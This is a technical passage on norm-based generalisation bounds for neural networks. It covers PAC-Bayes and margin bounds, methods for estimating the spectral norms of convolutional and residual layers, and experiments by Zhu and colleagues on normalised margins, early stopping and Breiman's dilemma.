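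The two 2017 bounds share the norm product but differ in the correction factor. Neyshabur and colleagues' factor was smaller than the original ℓ1 version for dense weight matrices and larger for extremely sparse ones. The revised version, which uses row lengths, is never worse than theirs, apart from logarithmic factors, because the lengths of h rows add up to at most √h · Fᵢ. The two agree when all rows have the same length, and Neyshabur and colleagues accept that the revised bound is better.

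Their method treats every weight as equally sensitive to noise. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, instead adjust the noise to the network. They use a sensitivity matrix to bound how much noise in each direction can change the scores, then compute the noise distribution that minimises a bound on D. This distribution puts less noise in sensitive directions and more in the others.

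The gain depends on the sensitivity matrix. In the simplest case, which treats all weights within a layer alike, h² replaces the factor h · ln(kh) under the square root, so the bound is worse for wide networks. If each layer has only as many important directions as there are classes, the number of classes replaces that factor instead. With eight layers, 1,000 units per layer and ten classes, this makes the complexity term about 30 times smaller. Networks without this structure need the h² version. Both versions still contain the norm product.

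### How large the bounds are

The proof by Bartlett and colleagues includes a version of the theorem with explicit constants, for networks whose norms stay below limits chosen in advance. Its complexity term is at least

72 · ln(2h) · ln n · ‖X‖ · C / (γn).

We can calculate a lower limit on the complexity term for a network like AlexNet, assuming 50,000 training images of equal length r, eight layers, zero reference matrices, and h = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR image. No margin can exceed √2 · r times the norm product, so γ must be smaller than that, or every training example counts as a margin error. The correction factor is at least 8^(3/2), about 22.6, because each ratio bᵢ/sᵢ is at least 1. The norm product and r then cancel, and the complexity term is more than 480, whatever the weights.

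A bound of 480 gives no information about the test error. Reducing even this minimum below 1 would take more than 60 billion training images. The bound for a real network is even larger, because a ratio of 1 requires a layer in which only one unit has nonzero incoming weights.

*PAC-Bayesian Margin Bounds for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the PAC-Bayes version is also too pessimistic, by orders of magnitude for convolutional layers. According to that bound, the deeper VGG-16 would need about ten times as much training data as AlexNet, although both learn from the same data set without overfitting. The paper's own bound is orders of magnitude tighter, but on real trained networks it is still worse than a bound that just counts parameters.

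Neyshabur and colleagues explain that, even with the most favourable margins, a norm-based bound can beat such a count only when Fᵢ is well below √(h/k) · sᵢ. A rotation fails this test because its Fᵢ equals √h · sᵢ. The weight matrices need some special structure, such as a few dominant directions or many units with similar weights.

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, computed both 2017 bounds and several others, with all their constants, for networks with a single hidden layer of up to 262,144 units. They used two binary classification tasks, telling the digit 1 from 7 and aeroplanes from cars. Only their own bound stayed below 1 in every setting, including a network with more than 200 million weights trained on 13,007 examples. It replaces the matrix norms with a path norm, which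 multiplies the distance each hidden unit's incoming weights have moved from their initial values by the size of its outgoing weight, and sums these products over all units. The width appears in this bound only through a logarithm, whereas both 2017 bounds can grow with the square root of the width.

Deeper networks are harder to bound this way, because a product of norms can grow exponentially with the number of layers. *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2026) notes that most later norm-based bounds still contain such a product. In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Li and Xu (2026) instead count the directions that each layer's outputs effectively occupy. They report guarantees orders of magnitude tighter than norm-based ones. However, computing their bound from the training data alone requires a further condition, and verifying that condition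 is still an open problem.

PAC-Bayes bounds can be informative when researchers optimise them numerically for a particular network. As Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge, Dziugaite and Roy had already computed such a bound in 2017 that was below 1 and distinguished true from random labels. However, a bound optimised this way no longer has a simple formula in terms of margins and norms.

A bound of 480 could still rank networks correctly. For one architecture on one data set, the large factor that multiplies C/γ is the same at every epoch, so only C/γ and the training margin error can change the ranking. But the theorem does not guarantee that the ranking is correct, and experimental results are mixed. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) notes that norm-based bounds sometimes correlate negatively with generalisation.

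## How the product of layer norms is computed for convolutional and residual networks

The norm product requires the spectral norm of every layer. Image classifiers consist mostly of convolutional layers, which store a kernel rather than the full matrix that multiplies the input. Researchers estimate that matrix's norm in several ways, and small differences between the estimates compound when the norms are multiplied across layers.

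### One window and the whole image

A convolutional layer stores a small array of weights, the kernel, and applies it across the image. An image has several numbers at each position, one per channel, such as its red, green and blue values. With a 3 × 3 kernel and c input channels, the layer combines the 9c numbers in each 3 × 3 window into one number for each output channel. The stride is the number of positions the layer moves between windows.

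A 3×3 kernel with c input channels can be reshaped into a matrix with one row per output channel and 9c columns. The spectral norm of this matrix is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a single window, while the layer's own spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a whole image. The two differ because windows overlap. With stride 1, each input value belongs to up to nine windows, so the squared lengths of all the windows add up to at most nine times the squared length of the image. The layer's norm is therefore at most three times the matrix's norm, and it is always at least as large as the matrix's norm.

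A one-dimensional example with one channel shows how the norm of the reshaped kernel can differ from the norm of the layer. The kernel (1, 2, −1) replaces each value with the previous value, plus twice the value itself, minus the next value. Reshaped into a matrix with a single row, the kernel has spectral norm √6, about 2.45. But the layer turns the repeating signal 1, 0, −1, 0 into 2, 2, −2, −2, which increases the signal's norm by a factor of 2√2, about 2.83, the layer's true norm. The kernel (1, 2, 1) also has a reshaped norm of √6, but its layer multiplies a constant signal by 4.

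The reshaped norm can still be useful for regularisation. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, reduced a residual network's test error on CIFAR-10 from 6.2% to 5.3% by repeatedly capping its layers' singular values at a fixed limit. Doing the same to the reshaped kernels gave the same best accuracy. As a divisor for margins, however, the reshaped norm can be too small. For five layers with the kernel (1, 2, −1), the product of the reshaped norms is about 88, but if every unit stays active, the network stretches some signals by (2√2)⁵, about 181.

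### Power iteration

For 32 × 32 images with 64 channels, the matrix of the whole layer has 65,536 rows and as many columns, or more than four billion entries. Power iteration estimates its largest singular value without ever writing the matrix out:

1. Choose a random input u of length 1.
2. Apply the layer to u without its bias. The length of the output is the current estimate of the norm.
3. Rescale the output to length 1.
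4. Apply the transpose of the layer, which sends each output value back to the inputs it came from, with the same weights.
5. Rescale the result to length 1, and return to step 2 with this as the new u.

Each iteration takes about as much computation as two passes through the layer, and the method works with any stride and padding.

We can write u as a sum of components along the layer's singular directions. One round multiplies each component by the square of its singular value, so the component with the largest singular value gradually dominates. This can take many rounds when the two largest singular values are close. If the second is only 1% below the largest, the ratio of its component to the leading one shrinks by about 2% per round and takes about 35 rounds to halve.

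A run that stops early underestimates the spectral norm, because no input of length 1 can produce an output longer than that norm, and the output for u is that long only when u lies entirely in the leading direction. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on random 2,000 × 1,000 matrices, the estimate was on average 3.3% too low after 10 rounds and 0.14% too low after 100. An underestimate of 3.3% in each of five layers makes the norm product about 15% too small and the normalised margins about 18% too large.

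### Fourier transforms and Gram iteration

An exact calculation is possible if the image wraps around, so that a window crossing the right edge continues on the left. A convolution then turns any wave into a wave of the same frequency and changes only its strength and phase. With one channel, the spectral norm is the largest factor by which any wave is strengthened. For the kernel (1, 2, −1) and a wave of frequency θ, this factor is

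|e^(−iθ) + 2 − e^(iθ)| = 2√(1 + sin²θ).

It is largest at θ = π/2, which is the signal of period four used above, and its value there is 2√2.

With several channels, each frequency has a small matrix instead of a single factor. The matrix has one row per output channel and one column per input channel. Sedghi and colleagues proved that the layer's singular values are exactly the singular values of all these small matrices, taken together. Their program computes the Fourier transform and the singular values in one line of code each. For 32 × 32 images and 64 channels, it needs roughly a million times fewer operations than decomposing the full matrix. *LFA applied to CNNs* (2025) reduces the computation further, to linear growth, with a related method called local Fourier analysis.

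Most networks pad images with zeros instead of wrapping them around. This makes little difference to the norms for the small kernels in common use. Delattre and colleagues compared the exact wrap-around norms in a ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 main layers, with estimates from 100 rounds of power iteration on the zero-padded layers. The two differed by less than 1% in every convolutional layer. The gap grows with kernel size and shrinks as the image gets larger.

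The same paper introduced Gram iteration, which is fast and never underestimates the norm of the matrix it is applied to. It multiplies a matrix by its own transpose, does the same to the result, and so on. Each multiplication squares the singular values, so the largest soon dominates the Frobenius norm, and taking the appropriate root returns the estimate to the original scale. For the matrix diag(2, 1), the successive estimates are

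√(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24, (2⁴ + 1⁴)^(1/4) ≈ 2.03, (2⁸ + 1⁸)^(1/8) ≈ 2.001.

On the random matrices, ten rounds reduced the error to about 0.0007%, in less than a fifth of the time that 100 rounds of power iteration took. For a convolution, the method runs on the small Fourier matrices. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) extended the method to zero padding, either by working on the kernel directly or by multiplying the wrap-around estimate by a correction factor. Both versions give a guaranteed upper bound.

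### Bounds from the absolute values of the weights

In their experiments on normalised margins, Zhu, Huang and Yao (2018), in *On Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks*, mostly used an estimate that takes less computation. With one channel, the output of a convolution is a sum of shifted copies of the input, each multiplied by one weight. Shifting the input doesn't increase its ℓ2 norm, so the convolution's spectral norm is at most the kernel's ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its weights.

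With several channels, let A be the sum of the absolute values of all the weights in the kernel. Let B be the largest such sum over the weights that connect one input channel to one output channel. Then

spectral norm ≤ √(A · B).

A second bound takes account of the stride. With a k × k kernel and stride S, each input value belongs to at most D = ⌈k/S⌉² windows, where the brackets mean rounding up. If M is the largest absolute value of any weight, then

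spectral norm ≤ √(D · A · M).

For a 3 × 3 kernel, D is 9 at stride 1 and 4 at stride 2. The first bound is at least as good at stride 1, because B is at most 9M, but the second can be better at larger strides. The small networks that Zhu and colleagues trained use stride 2 in all five convolutional layers.

These bounds do not depend on the signs of the weights. The kernel (1, 2, −1) has an ℓ1 norm of 4, which the layer could reach only if the three products of weight and input had the same sign in every window. With inputs of ±1, a window with signs +, +, − gives an output of 4, but the next window starts with +, − and gives at most 2 in absolute value. Over five such layers, the ℓ1 norms multiply to 1,024 and the true norms to 181, so the bound is about 5.7 times the true product.

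An overstatement that stays the same throughout training is harmless, because it divides every margin by the same extra factor, which is equivalent to changing the threshold γ. But the overstatement can change as the kernels change. If training turned all five kernels from (1, 2, −1) into (1, 2, 1), the true norm product would rise by a factor of 5.7, but the ℓ1 norms and the reshaped norms would not change.

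The overstatement also grows with the number of channels. Consider a random 3 × 3 kernel with c input and c output channels, stride 1, and independent Gaussian weights with mean zero and variance 1/(9c). At each frequency, every entry of the c × c Fourier matrix is a sum of nine weights with different phases, so it has variance 1/c. When c is large, the largest singular value of such a matrix is close to 2 and does not grow with c. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove a related result for layers with sufficiently more input than output channels. With probability at least 99%, all the singular values lie between two constants that do not depend on the image size or the number of channels.

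The ℓ1-based bound behaves differently. The average absolute value of a weight is about 0.27/√c, so A, a sum over 9c² weights, is about 2.4 · c^(3/2). B is at least the average sum for a pair of channels, about 2.4/√c. The bound is therefore at least about 2.4√c:

| Channels | True norm | ℓ1-based bound, at least | Overstatement over five layers, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 2 | 24 | about 250,000 |
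| 400 | about 2 | 48 | about 8 million |

Errors also compound in trained networks, whose kernels are not random. Delattre and colleagues bounded the Lipschitz constant of VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers, using several estimators. The exact wrap-around norms gave a bound 1.14 times as large as 100 rounds of power iteration did. An approximation based on four reshaped versions of each kernel gave a bound 24 times as large, an average overstatement of less than 30% per layer. The fastest estimator, which overstated a typical layer's norm five- to sixfold, gave a bound almost five billion times as large.

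### Batch normalisation

When a layer is followed by batch normalisation, its factor in the product must account for the normalisation's scaling as well as the kernel's norm. For each channel, batch normalisation subtracts the mean, divides by √(σ² + ε), multiplies by a learned number a and adds another learned number, where σ² is the channel's variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the mean and variance come from the current batch, but the network also keeps running averages to use after training. With these averages fixed, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by the constant a/√(σ² + ε) and adds another constant. The added constant cancels when we subtract the output for one input from the output for another.

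Zhu and colleagues therefore fold the multiplication into the kernel, replacing its weights w with

w · a / √(σ² + ε),

and use the norm of the rescaled layer. Without this step, the norm product would depend on a scale that has no effect on the network. Multiplying a kernel by 10 also multiplies σ by 10, so apart from the effect of ε, the outputs after batch normalisation stay the same. The norm of the original kernel rises tenfold, but the norm of the rescaled kernel does not change.

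A simpler rule multiplies the kernel's original norm by the largest value of |a|/√(σ² + ε) over all channels. This is still an upper bound, but it can be looser. For example, if a layer has weight matrix diag(2, 1) and channel factors of 0.5 and 1, the rescaled matrix is the identity, which has norm 1, but the simpler rule gives 2.

### Residual blocks

In the residual networks that Zhu and colleagues used, each block adds the outputs of two parallel paths. The main path has two convolutions with an activation between them, and the shortcut has one convolution. Batch normalisation follows each convolution. Let p be the norm of the shortcut and q₁ and q₂ the norms on the main path, all after folding in batch normalisation. When two inputs differ, the difference between the block's outputs is the sum of the differences along the two paths, so the block stretches distances by at most

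p + a · q₁ · q₂,

where a is now the Lipschitz constant of the activation on the main path. In many residual networks, the shortcut passes its input on unchanged, so p = 1. Multiplying the bounds of all the blocks and the remaining layers gives the divisor for the whole network.

This bound can be loose because it assumes that the two paths reinforce each other. If the shortcut passes on x and the main path produces −0.5x, the block halves every distance, so its Lipschitz constant is 0.5, but the bound is 1.5. Over ten such blocks, the product of the bounds is too large by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Power iteration cannot remove this error because it requires a linear map, so it applies to each convolution separately and not to a block that contains an activation.

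Luo and colleagues give a more general rule for networks with arbitrary skip connections whose branches are added together. One multiplies the Lipschitz constants along each path from input to output, then adds the products. For two residual blocks with identity shortcuts, whose main branches have constants r₁ and r₂, this gives 1 + r₁ + r₂ + r₁r₂, which equals the product of the block bounds, (1 + r₁)(1 + r₂).

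### Activations and pooling

Like ReLU, tanh has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and can always be left out of the product. Luo and colleagues calculate a constant of 1/4 for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Earlier work had given the sigmoid's constant as 1. Twenty GELU layers would multiply the bound by about 11.5. In a network without shortcuts, this factor is the same at every epoch, so it can be ignored when comparing epochs, but it must be included when calculating a guaranteed distance to the decision boundary.

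The same applies to pooling layers, which summarise each window by its largest or average value. If the windows of a max-pooling layer don't overlap, its Lipschitz constant is 1. With 3 × 3 windows and stride 2, an input value can belong to up to four windows, so the layer can at most quadruple the squared distance between two inputs, and therefore at most double the distance.

In a residual block, the Lipschitz constant of an activation after the addition can be dropped because it multiplies both paths, but the constant of an activation on the main path must be kept because it multiplies only that path. If the main path has a sigmoid and the shortcut leaves its input unchanged, the bound is 1 + q₁q₂/4. If q₁q₂ rises from 4 to 8 during training, this bound rises by 50%, from 2 to 3. Without the factor of 1/4, it would rise by 80%, from 5 to 9, and the normalised margins would appear to shrink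 too much.

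## A small convolutional network whose margins locate overfitting

Researchers can track a network's normalised margins through training by recomputing the norm product after every epoch. Zhu and colleagues did this for a small convolutional network trained on images, some of which were mislabelled. The network's largest normalised margins began to shrink at about the epoch when its test error began to rise. The experiment also appears in a revised version of their paper, *Rethinking Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks* (Zhu, Huang and Yao, 2018), and in the journal version (Zhu, Huang and Yao, 2020).

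### The network and its margins

The network passes a 32 × 32 image through five convolutional layers, each with 50 channels, 3 × 3 kernels and stride 2. The stride halves the image's width and height at each layer, so the last layer outputs one number per channel. Batch normalisation and ReLU follow every convolution. A fully connected layer turns the 50 numbers into ten scores. The network has 92,610 parameters.

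Zhu and colleagues trained the network on CIFAR-10 after randomly permuting 10% of the labels. About a tenth of these 5,000 labels should still be correct by chance, leaving roughly 4,500 wrong. They computed the divisor for the normalised margins from ℓ1-based bounds on the layers' norms.

Training error fell steadily to zero, but test error began to rise after about 10 epochs. Small normalised margins grew throughout training, while large ones grew until about epoch 10 and then shrank. Zhu and colleagues call this change a phase transition.

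The transition is visible in a plot of the training margin error against γ, with one curve per epoch. If every margin grows between two epochs, the later curve lies below the earlier one everywhere. After the phase transition the curves cross, because the later network has fewer small margins but also fewer large ones.

### Why the largest margins shrink

Zhu and colleagues explain the transition by the network's limited capacity. Late in training, the network still misclassifies only the hard and mislabelled examples. Fitting them lowers the loss substantially, while changing a margin that is already large barely affects it. If the network cannot increase both kinds of margin at once, training reduces the large ones to fit the remaining examples.

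The loss determines the size of this imbalance. With two classes, the loss ln(1 + e^(−margin)) falls at the rate 1/(1 + e^margin) as the raw margin grows, which is about 0.95 at a margin of −3 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. A change to the weights that raises the margin of −3 by 0.01 and lowers the margin of 5 by 0.5 therefore reduces the total loss. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) points out that, with more than two classes, the label enters the gradient only through the difference between the network's probabilities and the label. That difference is close to zero for a confident, correct prediction.

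Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, trained a nine-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong. The mislabelled images contributed as much to the size of the gradient as all the other images together. In every layer, the average gradients of the two groups pointed in nearly opposite directions. Their cosine similarity stayed below −0.75 for most of the period in which the network learned the wrong labels, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions.

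Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025) observed the effect on predictions in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*. Once a ResNet-18 had passed its lowest test error and begun to fit wrong labels, at most half of the correctly labelled training images stayed correctly classified for eight epochs in a row. Both of these networks are much larger than the one with 50 channels, so the conflict is not limited to small networks. According to Zhu and colleagues, a large enough network can raise all its margins despite the conflict, as their 400-channel version did.

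The explanation also assumes that a network learns the correct labels first, which is the usual order. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) trained multilayer perceptrons with 20% of the labels corrupted. At epoch 5, the networks still predicted the original class for 96% of the corrupted examples, and they began to memorise the corrupted labels around epochs 10 to 12. But *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that networks trained on arithmetic tasks, with the full training set used in every update, fitted the wrong labels faster than the correct ones early in training. A three-layer network on MNIST did the same.

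A normalised margin can also shrink because its divisor, the norm product, grows. Suppose the product rises from 2 to 3 between two epochs. If a confident example's raw margin rises from 20 to 24, its normalised margin still falls from 10 to 8. A misclassified example whose raw margin stays at −2 moves from −1 to −0.67, which looks like an improvement. Growth in the divisor can therefore produce part of the phase transition even if no raw margin shrinks. Zhu and colleagues do not separate this effect from shrinking raw margins, though both are compatible with their explanation. Fitting a wrong label on an image that resembles correctly labelled ones requires the scores to change quickly over a short distance, which takes a larger Lipschitz constant.

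### A bound with a fixed threshold

Zhu and colleagues derive two inequalities to justify reading test error from training margins. Let K be the number of classes, and let R now be the Rademacher complexity of the individual class scores of the normalised networks. Fix two thresholds γ₁ < γ₂, neither of them negative, before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the network at every epoch satisfies

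share of new examples with normalised margin below γ₁ ≤ share of training examples with normalised margin below γ₂ + 4K · R / (γ₂ − γ₁) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

With γ₁ = 0 and γ₂ = γ, the left side is the test error and the first term on the right is the training margin error at γ, apart from ties. The inequality does not include the number of epochs because it holds for all networks in the class at once.

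The proof starts from a ramp loss that falls from 1 at γ₁ to 0 at γ₂. Its slope has magnitude 1/(γ₂ − γ₁), so the argument with two samples and random signs gives a complexity term of 2/(γ₂ − γ₁) times the complexity of the margins. It remains to show that the complexity of the margins is at most 2K · R.

A margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. We can write the correct class's score as a sum over all K classes, multiplying each class's score by 1 if that class is correct and by 0 otherwise. This factor is one half plus or minus one half, so each class contributes two terms. Flipping some of the random signs in a fixed pattern leaves them random, so each term contributes at most R/2. The K classes together contribute at most K · R.

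For the highest other score, the proof uses the fact that the complexity of a maximum of K functions is at most the sum of their complexities, which is again K · R. But the "other" classes differ from example to example, so Zhu and colleagues cap every margin at 2γ₂. This doesn't change the loss, because the ramp loss is already 0 above γ₂. The capped margin equals the correct score minus a maximum over all K classes, where 2γ₂ is subtracted from the correct class's score before taking the maximum. These subtractions do not depend on the network, so they average to zero over the random signs. A more direct treatment of the maximum would give a factor of K² instead of K.

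The theorem as stated restricts only the Lipschitz constant of the networks. The biases need a limit too, because adding a constant to a score doesn't change the Lipschitz constant, and R is infinite if the added constant can be arbitrarily large.

Nobody can compute R for such a class in practice, so Zhu and colleagues treat it as a constant. They hope that for some γ the margin error and the test error rise and fall together. The theorem does not guarantee this, because an upper bound on the test error can reach its minimum at a different epoch from the test error itself.

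### A threshold that changes during training

The first inequality requires the same γ for the whole run, but the best trade-off between the margin error and the complexity term depends on the size of the current network's margins. If the normalised margins double between epoch 3 and epoch 10, nearly every example at epoch 3 may be a margin error under a threshold that suits epoch 10.

The second inequality fixes a share q of the training examples instead. Let Q be the quantile margin at q, the normalised margin that a share q of the training examples do not exceed. Suppose that no input is longer than M and that the network has k layers. For any fixed q and any τ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ, the network at every epoch with Q > τ satisfies

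test error ≤ q + 8K · R / Q + √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) + √(ln log₂(4(M + k)/τ) / n).

Because Q depends on the current network, the threshold now changes with the margins, and only the 1/Q term varies between epochs.

To derive this, Zhu and colleagues apply the first inequality to a whole grid of thresholds:

1. If the divisor counts the biases as additional weights and the layers' norms are at least 1, no normalised margin exceeds 2(M + k). The grid consists of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of this maximum.
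2. The inequality for the j-th threshold gets an extra allowance of √(ln j / n). This reduces its probability of failing by a factor of at least j², so the probabilities for the whole grid still add up to less than δ.
3. For a network with quantile margin Q, take the largest threshold on the grid that does not exceed Q. At most a share q of the training examples have margins below it, which gives the first term.
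4. That threshold is more than Q/2, so the complexity term is less than 8K · R / Q, twice what it would be at Q itself.

The condition Q > τ limits how far down the grid must extend, and the last term, which accounts for the grid, is small. A CIFAR image with values between 0 and 1 has length at most about 55. With six layers, 50,000 examples and τ as small as one millionth, that term is about 0.008.

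The larger problem is the q term itself. Random guessing among ten classes gives an error of 90%, so at q = 0.95 the inequality's upper limit on the error is already worse than guessing, even without the other terms. The inequality is therefore useless as a guarantee at the high values of q that work best in the experiments. Zhu and colleagues use only the trend in 1/Q.

### Two stopping rules

Each inequality suggests a rule for choosing an epoch using training data. Both rules require computing the norm product and the margins of all training examples after every epoch. The first rule keeps the network with the lowest margin error at a fixed γ. The second keeps the network with the lowest 1/Q, or equivalently the largest quantile margin, at a fixed q.

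The following table uses invented numbers for a training set of ten examples.

| Epoch | Normalised margins, in increasing order | Training error | Margin error at γ = 8.5 | Quantile margin at q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2, −1, −1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 30% | 100% | 5 |
| 5 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 20% | 90% | 7 |
| 10 | −1, 0.5, 1.5, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 11, 12 | 10% | 70% | 10 |
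| 20 | −0.5, 1, 2, 3.5, 4.5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 11 | 10% | 80% | 8 |
| 40 | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0% | 90% | 7 |

The quantile margin at q = 0.8 is the eighth margin in each row. Both rules select epoch 10, although the training error keeps falling until epoch 40. They select it only because γ and q are large. At γ = 2, the margin error falls from 50% at epoch 2 to 20% at epoch 40, so the first rule would select the last epoch. At γ = 13, the margin error is 100% at every epoch, so the rule cannot select one.

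In the real network, the margin error at γ = 9.8 and the inverse quantile margin followed the test error. Both measures reached their minimum before the network overfitted when the labels were permuted, and near the epoch when the network had trained sufficiently when the original labels were used.

Zhu and colleagues prefer the quantile margin to a fixed threshold γ. In a 400-channel network whose test error had two local minima, the quantile margin at q = 0.95 located both. A single γ rarely can, because the two minima require different thresholds.

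They marked the minimum of each curve over the complete run. Someone who wants to stop during training can't see the later epochs and has to decide how long to wait after an apparent minimum.

### How Zhu and colleagues chose γ and q

For each γ, Zhu and colleagues computed the rank correlation over epochs between the training margin error and each of the ordinary training and test errors. The margin error followed the training error at small γ and the test error at large γ. The pattern was the same with Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ, and with low and high values of q for the quantile margin.

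The result for small γ is partly true by definition, since the margin error at γ = 0 is the training error, but the result for large γ is an empirical finding about this network. The network's margins on test images also went through a phase transition, with the large ones first growing and then shrinking. But a rank correlation weights every pair of epochs equally, so a high value does not show that the two curves reach their minimum at the same epoch.

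The correlation with test error peaks at γ = 9.8. Test labels therefore helped to choose this threshold, so the rule does not predict overfitting from training data alone. Anyone with enough labelled test images to find the right γ could monitor the error on those images instead. To predict overfitting, a threshold chosen on one run would have to work on another. The closest evidence for this is that 9.8 worked for both the permuted and the original labels, but both cases used the same architecture and images.

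The units of γ also make it hard to reuse. Zhu and colleagues report ℓ1-based divisors of order 10¹⁷ for a 100-channel version of the network. With a divisor that large, a normalised margin of 9.8 would require a raw margin of about 10¹⁸, but trained image classifiers have raw margins closer to 10. The plotted margins must therefore include another constant factor. This factor does not affect comparisons within one run, but without knowing it, readers cannot apply the value 9.8 to another network.

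A quantile does not have this problem. Multiplying all margins by a constant multiplies Q by the same constant and leaves the best epoch unchanged, so a value of q can at least carry over from one network to another. However, Zhu and colleagues chose q in the same way as γ, at the peak of the correlation with test error. Their text, including the revised version, gives q = 6.8, presumably a misprint, since q is a share between 0 and 1 and the figure for this experiment uses 0.6. Another figure for the same network uses 0.8, and the first version of the paper recommends at least 0.9. If all these values work, the exact choice matters little, but a few selected plots are not enough to establish that.

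Detecting the phase transition does not require test labels. One could stop training when most of the upper quantile margins begin to fall, whatever their exact values. Zhu and colleagues left the design of such a rule to later work.

A simpler way to choose a stopping point is to track accuracy on held-out examples with equally noisy labels. Toner (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, shows that this gives a nearly optimal stopping point in many typical settings. With permuted labels like those of Zhu and colleagues, a network with accuracy a on correct labels has an expected accuracy of 0.9a + 0.01 when a random tenth of the labels are permuted, so the same epoch is best by both measures. This method requires setting aside some training data, but it needs neither clean labels nor a norm product.

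Yuan and colleagues count the training images whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch, average the count over several epochs and stop training when the average reaches its first local minimum. In their experiments, the count fell while the network learned the correct labels and rose when it began to fit the wrong ones. Like the margin rules, this method uses only training data, but it doesn't require a Lipschitz estimate or a threshold on the margins.

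### Normalised losses instead of thresholds

Liao, Miranda and colleagues (2018), in *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks*, compared networks of the same architecture that had all reached zero training error but differed in test error. They created these differences by training the networks on partly corrupted labels before switching to the correct ones, or by varying the size of the initial weights. After training, they divided each layer's weights by their Frobenius norm and measured the normalised network's ordinary cross-entropy loss, which requires neither γ nor q.

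In a five-layer network, the training and test losses had no apparent relation before normalisation and a nearly linear one afterwards. For a three-layer network on CIFAR-10, the fitted line was

normalised test loss = 0.836 · normalised training loss + 0.377,

and it accounted for 99.98% of the variation in test loss. Dividing by the ℓ1 norm instead of the Frobenius norm gave almost the same line.

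Normalisation makes the training and test losses close. Liao and colleagues conclude from this closeness that classical generalisation bounds are surprisingly tight. On MNIST, normalisation reduced the average score of the most likely class from about 60.6 to 0.027. With scores that small, the network gives each of the ten classes a probability of nearly 1/10, and the loss is close to ln 10, about 2.303, whatever the network predicts. A network trained on random labels also had almost equal normalised losses, although it made no training errors and did no better than chance on test images.

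The fitted line passes almost exactly through the point where both losses equal ln 10, so we can rewrite it as

ln 10 − test loss ≈ 0.836 · (ln 10 − training loss).

Each network kept about 84% of its advantage over chance on new images. This proportion was nearly the same for networks with different test errors, so the normalised training loss ranks them correctly by normalised test loss. The relation to test error was looser, and Liao and colleagues describe it as approximately monotonic.

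When all scores are close to zero, the loss is almost exactly ln 10 minus the average amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the mean of the ten scores. The normalised loss therefore behaves much like an average margin, in which large margins count as much as small ones. In the invented table, the average margin rises from 2.4 at epoch 2 to 5.5 at epoch 10 and falls to 4.75 by epoch 40, so it also changes direction at epoch 10.

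Liao and colleagues recommend monitoring the normalised training loss to decide when to stop training. However, their experiments compare different networks after training and do not test this advice on a single run in which test error starts to rise.

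## Wider networks whose margins stop tracking test error

Fitting the mislabelled images reduced some of the 50-channel network's large margins, and this reduction marked the start of overfitting. Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with wider versions of the same network. At 400 channels, the whole distribution of training margins kept improving while test error rose. This is an example of Breiman's dilemma in a neural network, which experiments with arc-gv had already shown in boosted trees.

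### From 50 to 400 channels

Only the number of channels in each convolutional layer changed, while the images (CIFAR-10), the share of permuted labels (10%) and the depth stayed the same.

| Channels | Parameters | Parameters per training image | Large training margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92,610 | 1.9 | grow, then shrink |
| 100 | 365,210 | 7.3 | grow, then shrink |
| 400 | 5,780,810 | 116 | keep growing |

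At 100 channels, the margins behaved as they had at 50, on both training and test images. At 400 channels, the curves of training margin error against γ no longer crossed, and later curves lay below earlier ones at every γ, although test error had started to rise.

Both stopping rules then fail because they always select the last epoch. If the margin error falls from each epoch to the next at every γ, it is lowest at the last epoch, where every quantile margin is also largest. Changing γ or q cannot help, because the rules can select an earlier epoch only if some margins shrink.

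Zhu and colleagues call the 400-channel network over-expressive for this data, because it can fit the mislabelled images without sacrificing its large margins.

### Rank correlations between training and test margins

Heat maps compare test and training margin errors across all thresholds at once. The colour at each point (γ₁, γ₂) gives Spearman's ρ, over the epochs of one run, between the margin error on the test images at threshold γ₁ and the margin error on the training images at threshold γ₂. A high correlation at γ₁ = 0 means that the training margin error at that γ₂ rises and falls with the ordinary test error.

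At 50 and 100 channels, the maps have two bright blocks along the diagonal. Training and test margins change together when both are small or both are large, but small margins correlate poorly with large ones. Test error correlates with the large margins, which is why a threshold like 9.8 worked.

At 400 channels, the pattern changes from blocks to two vertical bands. This happens when the training margin error falls at every epoch for every γ₂. Ranking the epochs by this error then always puts them in reverse order of time, so the correlation depends only on how steadily the test margin error at γ₁ fell during training. For γ₁ at or below zero, the correlation is low at every γ₂, so a better choice of γ₂ would not have made the prediction work.

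### Other networks and data sets

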